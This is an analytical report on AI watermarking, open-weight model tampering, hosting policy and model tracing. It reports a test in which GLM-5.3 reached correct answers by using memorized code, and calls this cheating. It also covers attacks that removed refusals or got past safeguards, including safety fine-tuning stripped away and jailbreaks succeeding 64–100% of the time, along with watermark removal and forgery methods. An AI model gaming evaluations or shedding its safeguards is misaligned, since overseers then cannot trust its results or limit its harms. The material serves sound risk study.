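Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, including Claude Fable 5.2 and several models released before the company adopted watermarking. The marks apply worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes certain settings. Image files from Claude get a C2PA manifest but no watermark in the pixels.

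OpenAI has been more cautious about text. In October 2026 it began adding watermarks to text for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the European Union, and it made them optional for businesses that build on its models elsewhere. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from OpenAI, calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations". OpenAI's images have carried both SynthID and C2PA since May, and supported audio has carried SynthID since July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

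| Company | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Watermark, worldwide | C2PA only | Not covered |
| OpenAI | Watermark for eligible EU users, optional for business customers elsewhere | SynthID and C2PA | SynthID |
| Google | SynthID in Gemini | SynthID | SynthID |

Google's paper states that SynthID marks all the company's AI-generated imagery and also works on audio and text. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has built the text version into Gemini. Bonk (2026) reports in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that Google began letting users remove the visible mark from their content in August, while the invisible one stays. People who see a picture without the visible mark therefore need a detector to learn that AI made it.

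Anyone can check an image or audio file for OpenAI's marks on a public website, but OpenAI and Anthropic offer their text detectors only to approved organisations. OpenAI says it restricts access because its text detector can miss marks and raise false alarms.

Even for these products, a missing watermark, like a missing manifest, proves little about where a file came from. OpenAI warns that its image and audio checker can miss content made before the marks were available, content from unsupported products, and files damaged by editing or compression.

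### Deliberate removal

Researchers have removed leading image watermarks without knowing how the watermarks work. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* describes an attack that succeeded more than half the time on images from several AI systems, including some marked with SynthID and Stable Signature. The attackers didn't need access to the detector or even to know whether an image had a watermark.

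The attack exploits the requirements that make a watermark useful. A watermark has to be invisible and survive cropping and shrinking, which, according to the Waterloo team, leaves designers few places to put it. It has to be in subtle regularities in how brightness varies across the picture, and an attacker can disturb those regularities without visibly changing the picture.

Removal succeeded just over half the time, which does not support the university's conclusion that any image watermark can be removed. An attacker without access to a detector also cannot tell which marks survived.

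Developers do not claim that their marks are impossible to remove. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is unachievable and say they tried to make the main attacks "as difficult and expensive as possible". They tested SynthID against some weaker attacks in which another AI model redraws the picture. They also suggest limiting how often outsiders can query the detector. Those limits help against people who keep adjusting a picture until the detector misses the mark, but not against the Waterloo method, which never uses the detector.

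The companies also answer that a watermark is one layer among several. OpenAI combines its marks with signed records, and its public checker draws no conclusion when it finds neither. This is the right policy, but somebody who removes both can still turn an identifiable AI image into one of unknown origin. In a study for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, Fritz (2026) also found no complete solution among the available techniques.

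Enough rewriting will remove a text watermark, without any special method. Tools that promise to remove watermarks appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement in August. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026) reports that nobody had verified the tools' claims, and that they often just delete metadata or hidden characters. Claude's watermark uses neither, so deleting them would leave it intact.

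### Whether a better watermark could resist every attack

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that no watermark can withstand every attacker with realistic computing power, provided two assumptions hold. The attacker must be able to judge whether an altered text or picture is still good, and to make small random changes that often preserve quality and can eventually lead to any other good output.

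Many good essays could answer a particular exam question. An AI writes one of them with a watermark, and an attacker then repeatedly makes random changes to it, keeping only those that leave it as good as before. After enough changes, the essay is practically a random choice from all the good essays, regardless of which one the AI wrote. A detector with few false alarms can flag only a small share of good essays, so it will probably miss this one. The argument works for any watermark, and the attacker doesn't need the key.

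Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three text watermarks and on watermarks for image models. It removed all of them with only a minor loss of quality.

The first assumption is easy to accept for an essay, since a language model can grade the result, and Zhang and colleagues expect this to become easier as models improve. It less clearly holds for a fake photograph meant to incriminate a particular person. A random walk through all good photographs would soon lose the face and setting that made the picture useful, so the attacker also has to reject changes that lose them. That leaves fewer photographs to move through, and the proof applies only if the walk can still get far enough from the original picture, which the Waterloo result suggests it often can.

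The second assumption fails when there are only a few good answers. A one-line reply to a factual question can't be changed much and still be a good answer. But having so few options also leaves little room for a watermark, so this exception doesn't help the defender much.

A more important limit is that the proof covers what an attacker can do but doesn't address what the attack costs or how many people will bother. Somebody who posts thousands of AI-written reviews may not want to pay for hundreds of alterations to each. The result rules out a watermark that would reliably expose a determined forger, but not one that identifies most AI content from people who aren't trying to hide it.

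Anyone with a capable model of their own can also use it to write unmarked text, which is easier than using it to remove the watermark from someone else's text.

### Forged marks on genuine content

A false watermark can do more damage than a missing one, which only leaves the viewer without information. If a genuine video of police violence carries an AI watermark, people have a reason to dismiss it.

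Gowal and colleagues treat forgery as one of the two main threats to SynthID, along with removal. One defence against forgery makes each watermark depend on its image, so that a pattern copied from one image should not work on another. A second requires a suspicious image to match a stored fingerprint of an image that Google's AI produced. Storage costs and false matches would probably limit how long Google could keep the fingerprints. The published tests of SynthID cover everyday editing and give no success rate for forgery.

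A person may not need to forge a watermark to make real content look fake. Someone who wants to discredit a leaked memo could have Claude translate it and then circulate the translation, which would carry a genuine watermark. A trivial AI edit could also put a genuine watermark on a real photograph, just as it can add a misleading C2PA record. Defences against copied patterns don't help in these cases, because the watermark is authentic and the viewer is wrong only in concluding that the memo or photograph was fabricated.

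Anthropic describes a positive result only as a sign that Claude may have generated or processed the content, and platforms should not shorten this to "AI-generated".

### Marks in open-weight models

Text watermarks like Claude's change how a program picks each word from the model's probabilities. Anyone running an open-weight model can replace this program with an ordinary one that picks words at random according to those probabilities, which leaves no mark. SynthID's image encoder can also be left out, because it is separate from the model that makes the picture. Google has published code for using its text watermark with open-weight models, but using it is voluntary.

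Developers can instead put the mark in the model's parameters. Dao and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Stable Signature works on image models that first compose a compressed version of a picture and then turn it into pixels with a part called a decoder. The developer fine-tunes the decoder so that every picture it produces contains a fixed string of bits. GaussMark works on text. The developer adds small random numbers to some of a language model's parameters and keeps those numbers as the key. The detector uses the original model to calculate which parameter changes would make a passage more likely, then checks whether those changes correlate with the key.

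Users can't switch off either mark by leaving out a piece of code, so a business that runs the model as supplied will mark its output automatically. But users also have the model's parameters and can change them. Further training may gradually remove the mark, and a user might replace a marked image decoder with a compatible unmarked one. People can also attack the finished images, as the Waterloo team did with Stable Signature.

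Marks can also enter a model's parameters through its training data. *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes training smaller models on green-list text and testing their output. The z-score fell from about 20 in the original text to about 6 in the output, still above the threshold of 4. This is enough to suggest where the training data came from, but only because the original mark was so strong. A passage that started at 4.2 would fall to about 1.3 if it lost the same proportion.

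Gowal and colleagues consider watermarks particularly easy to remove when the watermarking networks are public, because an attacker can test changes against the decoder privately and without limit. They also warn that a public version could help people attack a similar private one.

Marks in the parameters are therefore most useful for labelling output when people use a model as its developer released it, and some can help identify the model itself. These marks cannot cover people who choose an open-weight model that never had one.

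## Releasing, hosting and tracing modified models

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so the best chance to prevent harm is before release. Afterward, hosting sites can refuse to distribute dangerous versions, and investigators can try to work out where unlabelled copies came from.

### Testing a model with its safeguards removed

Counting refusals tests only the version a developer releases, so before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI also tested copies that its researchers had altered as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

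OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialist training material and spend a seven-figure sum on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Most tampering studies assume a much weaker attacker, who spends tens of dollars.

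Researchers rewarded a model for answering unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to 0% without reducing its general ability. They also trained two versions to be as good as possible at specific tasks, one at biology, with access to a web browser, and the other at hacking.

In biology, the tampering had a large effect on one test, which asked long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, and the altered model beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The effects on the other tests were smaller because most of their questions were harmless in themselves, so the released model already answered them. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For one of these tests, biologists with PhDs wrote out procedures that they had used themselves and that were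 not available online, so that a model could not look up the answer.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below High. To make the comparison fair, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one internal biology test and lower on the rest. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models did about equally well on average.

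Training the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions did very little to improve its hacking. The researchers tested it on professional-level puzzles and simulated computer networks. Its score on the puzzles rose slightly, but by no more than the margin of error. On the networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. The released model had never refused these hacking tasks, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. It mostly failed for mundane reasons, such as misjudging time limits, struggling with its tools and giving up too early.

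Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues also found that on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. They say both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They did not alter the other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

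Comparing a new model with existing ones is reasonable for a single release but can miss risk that builds up over a series of them. If each developer shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, open-weight models could reach a High level without any single release looking like a big step. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

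Their test could also have missed something. They used fairly little training material and simple tools, and they did not give the model the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker can also keep the model for years and apply methods that did not exist in August 2025, so a developer's test result becomes less reassuring with time.

The study also helps explain why filtering seemed not to work for gpt-oss. OpenAI removed some hazardous text from the training data and cut several biology collections by about half, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without those cuts. O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more heavily in their biology experiment, trying to remove every relevant document. A model trained on half of a collection may well learn most of what the whole collection contains.

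### What developers disclose

OpenAI's test remains unusual. Casper and colleagues selected the ten organisations with the most model downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025, among those that had released a general-purpose model that year. They read the documentation for each organisation's most popular 2025 model, looking for five kinds of safety measure that a user cannot simply switch off.

| Safety measure | Models whose documentation mentions it |
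|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 of 10 |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace the model | 0 of 10 |

Of the six that describe data selection, only IBM's Granite 3.3 has a section on it, while the documents for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 give it one to three sentences. Some of the six describe choosing examples for later safety training rather than removing dangerous material from pretraining data, the form of data selection that seems to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues also looked at image and video models commonly used for deepfakes. Only the reports for FLUX and Alibaba's Wan mentioned any of the five measures, and both mentioned only data selection.

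These figures count only what developers reported. A company may have filtered its data or tested a tampered model without reporting it, and Casper and colleagues say explicitly that the table is not a scorecard. The table also leaves out the separate filtering models that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released. But a business choosing between two models has only the developers' documents to rely on, and for nine of the ten models those documents don't show how the model behaves after tampering.

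Developers may be silent partly because they have little to gain. A test like OpenAI's costs money and can only produce bad publicity or a reason to delay release. There is also no standard test, and Casper and colleagues worry that without one, developers could add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose. Outside researchers could do some of the testing, but some major developers of open-weight models discourage even good-faith testing with legal terms or technical obstacles.

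### Delaying the weights of GLM-5.3

In a staged release, a developer gives a small group access to the model and publishes the weights only after seeing how people use it. This leaves time to improve the safeguards or cancel the release. The Chinese company Z.ai did not mention staged releases in its documentation for GLM-4.5, one of the ten models that Casper and colleagues examined, but it used one for GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

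Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company's documentation describes these abilities as developing faster than expected. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese company had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

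During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai also sold access through its own service and published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash. The full model's weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use, and that only very large companies that want to offer the model as a service need a security review.

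Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is built into the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

The training does not seem to have achieved much. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed. Still, the rates are so high that a test somewhat more favorable to the model would probably lead to the same conclusion.

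The delay may have helped defenders more. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Two weeks is long enough to report a flaw but often too short to fix it, let alone to get the fix onto everyone's computers. Months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with similar abilities, only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues credit that programme with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

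Z.ai had also announced the length of the delay in advance, so it is unclear what finding would have made it wait longer. A staged release is most useful when the developer decides beforehand which results would stop it. Otherwise, its main benefit is a short head start for defenders.

Developers could also publish most of a model and keep the rest on their own servers, so that nobody could run it without them. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody knows how much harder this becomes with larger models. Such a model would also be slow, because the two parts would have to exchange data for every token. Another proposal is to publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.3's 753 billion.

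### What Hugging Face prohibits

After a model is released, people upload altered versions for others to download, mostly to Hugging Face, which can remove a model or close an account. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), which explained an earlier version of the company's rules, emphasised consent, open discussion between users, and "intervening only when necessary". That approach suits a dispute over a dataset of people's photographs, where somebody can object, but the eventual victims of a model that helps people break into computers don't know the model exists.

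Hugging Face's current policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces this clause in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* and notes that Hugging Face can also moderate material outside the listed categories, case by case, without defining how it will decide.

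These rules are hard to apply to a model without refusals. It will write malicious code if asked, but it will also answer medical questions or write violent fiction, and the person who altered it may not have intended it for hacking. If "designed to" refers to the uploader's purpose, Hugging Face has to infer that purpose from the model's name, its description and any extra training. The purpose is fairly clear if the model has had extra training in attacks, but unclear if it simply lacks refusals and has no stated purpose, even though such a model may be equally useful to a criminal.

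*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. This count misses altered models without such tags and may include several versions of the same model. It also does not measure how capable the models are or how many people use them. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives a total of 3,273,389 public models on the site in late November, of which the tagged models would be about 0.2%.

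Stokel-Walker found one removal, in early October, when Hugging Face took down a model that its uploader had explicitly advertised for offensive hacking. Other models from the same uploader stayed up under labels such as "unrestricted", and the uploader claimed that one of them refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. These decisions could reflect a consistent policy, but a weak one, because an uploader could comply by changing a model's description.

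But Hugging Face also continued to host models from other people that were openly meant for attacks. The creators of one claimed that in tests it had produced working ransomware and programs that record what a victim types. These models seem to violate the site's rules, even read narrowly. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one such model and not the others, so poor enforcement seems a more likely explanation than a careful distinction between them.

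GitHub, which hosts software projects, describes its test more fully in *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*. The company looks at a project in context, including how its creators configured and marketed it. It applies this test to tools for making child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda and non-consensual sexual images, but not to hacking tools. The same approach would suit hacking models, because a host could consider what the uploader trained the model to do as well as how they describe it on its page.

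### Why hosts miss models that break their rules

Hugging Face relies partly on users to report models. Hugging Face's *Moderation* says that reporting a model opens a public discussion on the site. This makes the complaint transparent, but it also alerts the uploader and may advertise the model to people who want it. When journalists asked in 2025 about models for making sexual deepfakes, a spokeswoman said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that she did not answer when asked whether the company searched for such models itself.

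Automatic checks work well for some problems. In November 2026, a security researcher scanned every public model on Hugging Face and found five that contained a hidden Windows program for taking over the user's computer. Users had downloaded these models a total of 2,428 times, and Hugging Face then disabled them. Two were labeled "uncensored", so people who download uncensored models can become victims themselves.

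A scanner can look for a program hidden in a model's file without running the model. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests requires running it on many of them, which takes far more computing. Casper and colleagues say nobody has the infrastructure to do this for all the models on a large site. Hugging Face could still check the labels that uploaders write, which would have been enough to find the models Stokel-Walker described.

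Removing a model from one site may also lead users to upload it to another. In 2025, a different model-sharing site announced that it would ban image models of real people, after pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the site's users organised to save the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. The site had given uploaders a short period before the removals, which also gave everyone else time to make copies. A host could probably limit re-uploads better by removing models without notice and sharing a list of them with other hosts.

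### Whether hosts should distribute models without refusals

One argument for hosting altered models is that removing refusals doesn't give a model a harmful purpose. A developer of refusal-removal software told Stokel-Walker that the result is just an "answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports the same developer's claim that most demand comes from legitimate research, but there is no good evidence for or against that claim. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, is worried about these models but accepts that security professionals can use them to investigate vulnerabilities.

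Hugging Face's experience shows why defenders want models that will discuss attacks. In July 2026, the company disclosed that an AI system had broken into its network. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, writes that its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but failed because this required submitting large amounts of real attack material. According to Axios, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, and the staff used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

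This is a strong argument for open-weight models but a weaker one for models without refusals. GLM-5.2 is a standard release, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone had to remove its safeguards first. Defenders also need to keep sensitive files on their own machines, which any capable open-weight model allows.

Woodward objects to mass distribution. He accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the finished product to everyone, and he calls such models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusal works inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn and would like researchers to find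 ways of customising models without removing nearly all of their restrictions.

The critics have the better argument about distribution. Removing refusals is easy for someone who knows how, so a security researcher loses little if a public site stops offering models with refusals already removed. The change would most affect people who lack the skill to do this themselves, including the casual criminals whom hosts have the best chance of stopping. A host could still give researchers access after checking who they are. One of the models that Stokel-Walker found requires users to accept conditions before downloading it, but that is not much of an obstacle to someone who plans to break the law.

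### Tracing a model without its name

Suppose an investigator finds an undocumented model with a meaningless name on a hosting site, and it answers every harmful request. If the investigator knew which model it came from, the original developer could help and the host could look for related copies. Casper and colleagues describe three techniques that might help trace it: watermarks in the parameters, lineage inference and proofs of training.

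A model watermark identifies the model itself, unlike watermarks in text and images, which identify a model's output. The developer has to add it before release. One type is an unusual behaviour, such as giving a particular odd answer to a secret question. An investigator can test for this by asking the question, even if a criminal keeps the model file private and offers the model only through a chat page.

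Another type of mark is a faint pattern in the model's parameters, which an investigator can check only with the model file. In a simple version, with invented numbers, the developer's secret key could assign +1 or −1 at random to each of a million parameters, and the developer would then shift each parameter by 0.0002 in that direction. If a typical parameter is about 0.02 above or below zero, the shift is only 1% of its size and hardly affects the model.

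The investigator multiplies every parameter by its +1 or −1 and averages the results. In an unmarked model, the positive and negative values nearly cancel, so the average is typically within 0.00002 of zero (0.02 ÷ √1,000,000). In the marked model, the average is about 0.0002. A value ten times as large would essentially never occur by chance. As with image watermarks, a stronger pattern would survive more changes but be easier to notice.

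Lineage inference needs no preparation by the developer. Training normally starts from random parameters, so separately trained models end up with unrelated parameters. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's parameters and usually changes them only a little. An investigator can therefore compare an unnamed model with well-known ones and calculate how likely any similarity would be if the two had been trained separately. Deleting the model's name and documents doesn't affect this comparison. The result can show which family a model belongs to, which also helps a developer enforce its licence. It doesn't identify who altered the model or establish that the refusals are gone.

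A proof of training is a cryptographic record that a developer makes while training a model. It lets an outsider confirm that a particular process produced the model's parameters, for example one that excluded a certain kind of data, without seeing the data. This would help check claims about data filtering, which buyers now have to take on trust. It is much less useful to an investigator tracing a modified model, because the proof applies only to the exact parameters the developer certified. The investigator can use it to confirm that a model is unaltered, but not to find out where an altered model came from.

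How well each technique works depends on what has happened to the model since its release:

| Change to the model | Watermark in the parameters | Lineage inference | Proof of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removed its name and documents | Still detectable | Works | Still matches, if the proof is available |
| Someone fine-tuned it | May be undetectable | Usually works | No longer matches |
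| Someone merged it with another model | May be undetectable | Unreliable, since most methods assume one parent | No longer matches |
| Someone trained a new model on its outputs | Often lost | Mostly fails | Does not apply to the new model |

Merging combines two or more models, often by averaging their parameters. If a parameter is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other, it becomes 0.4 in the merged model, which is equally far from both. Current lineage inference methods mostly look for a single parent, and Casper and colleagues say they can't yet reliably measure how much each of several parents contributed. Averaging a marked model with an unmarked one also halves the strength of a watermark like the one in the example, and a second merge can halve it again.

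Models made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an old one, are harder to trace. The new model can have a different size and design, so there may be no matching parameters to compare. Casper and colleagues mention a recent method that compares models by their behaviour and might help. They also warn that even the more durable watermarks remain vulnerable to distillation and to combinations of changes. However, distillation takes more work than fine-tuning, and someone who only wants to remove refusals doesn't need it. The ordinary altered models on hosting sites should therefore be among the easier ones to trace, unless their makers disguise the parameters.

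A more basic obstacle to proofs of training is that producing one for a model with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of training data would take a prohibitive amount of computing. The methods also work best for simple facts, such as whether the training data included a certain file. Complicated safety procedures are hard to express in a form that cryptography can check. Casper and colleagues expect these proofs to be useful only in niche applications.

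Lineage inference takes little compute for one pair of models but much more for a whole site. The 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face form about 5.4 trillion possible pairs. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping such a site with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and users may add thousands of new models every day. Mistakes would also add up. If a test wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a million, comparing every pair would produce about 5.4 million false links.

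A host could find altered copies of popular models without the complete map by comparing each new undocumented upload with a few hundred widely used models, skipping any whose design differs from the upload's. Checking 500 such uploads a day against 200 models each would take 100,000 comparisons and, at the same error rate, produce one false link about every ten days. A person could review the links and run the uploaded model to see whether it still refuses harmful requests.

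## Evidence of harm and the dispute over its size

Anyone can download thousands of models that do not refuse harmful requests, but that number does not show how much damage people do with them. Tests show that open-weight models have become powerful hacking tools, but it is hard to connect them to particular attacks. The evidence of harm is much stronger for sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent, because the image itself is the harm.

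### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A new hacking ability usually appears first in a closed model, whose developer can limit who uses it. Other companies then have some time to fix their software before an open-weight model gains the same ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that this period lasts four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

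AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open-weight model with a closed model that scored about the same and counted the months between their releases. One test had 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The tasks ranged from those needing only a general technical background to those needing more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

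The researchers also had models attempt a complete attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro was therefore presumably more than seven months behind the best closed models on this test, so the headline range fits the best open-weight model better than open-weight models in general.

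The simulated network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so their progress probably overstates what they could do against a well-protected company. But AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, as a determined attacker would. An attacker could also make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weaker model, for the price of one with Opus 4.5, because a full run cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5.

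Other estimates of the gap vary with the model and the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a combined hacking score from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated that the leading open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind in general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), put an earlier model, GLM-5.2, about six months behind in general ability and about four months behind in hacking.

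| Source | Open-weight model | What the test measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | A complete attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Combined hacking score | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking score | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 months |

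The date of measurement also affects the result. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. All of these estimates count from a closed model's release, but Raschka points out that companies may have had models that good for some time before releasing them.

### What tests of GLM-5.3 found

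The dispute over hacking centres on GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai released in August after a two-week delay. CAISI assessed the model in September and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues.

GLM-5.2's predecessor had been well behind the best closed models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser to measure how far a model gets toward a full exploit. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something the software should not allow. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

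Anthropic's tests two months later found almost no gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily produce. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, less than five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

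In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic is a competitor that gains from this comparison, and it chose the techniques. But tests by the security company Irregular, described in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), also point to weak safeguards. GLM-5.3 attempted 13 simulated attacks and refused none. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

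CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest why refusals made so little difference. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits as a technical task. Security professionals do the same work for good reasons, so a request need not look criminal. An attacker may therefore not need to tamper with such a model. CAISI did not test any copies with their refusals removed, so for hacking, these tests provide more evidence about safeguards that were weak from the start than about the effects of removing them.

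Some of the scores may also overstate GLM-5.3's ability. Irregular separately asked it to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs, and reviewed the runs in which it succeeded. In about 80% of them, the model had used the original code, which it had memorized in training. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the program with a memorized correct version, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that has always been there. Irregular had seen closed models do this too.

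An experiment on current software avoids much of this problem. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser before security fixes reached users. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to gain access to files on the user's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, though the Firefox research cost more than $100,000 in total. A similar effort against Chrome failed.

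### Lambert's argument that the harm has not appeared

On 6 October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that the warnings were not coming true. The weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also suggested that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine. He expected that a leak would have led to more attacks, but by speeding up existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump in risk.

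Lambert's best point in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) is that the people issuing warnings had made a testable prediction. Lambert cites the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. In late August, a model that was about as good at building exploits, by Anthropic's own measurements, became available for anyone to download. If such a model could cripple public infrastructure within weeks, clear signs should have appeared by October.

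The absence of public attributions is weak evidence against smaller harms. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a private computer leaves no records with Z.ai, and the victim can't see what software helped plan the break-in. Investigations can also take months. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers used the model in 20 serious break-ins during its first month, and that each had a 5% chance of being publicly linked to the model within that month. The chance of no public attributions would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 200 break-ins, it would be less than 1 in 20,000. A lack of attributions can therefore be strong evidence against a very large wave of attacks, but it can't rule out dozens of them.

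For the same reason, people who believe the model is already doing great damage can't cite missing attributions as evidence. An attack that leaves no trace of the model gives no more reason to blame GLM-5.3 than to blame a closed model or a skilled person.

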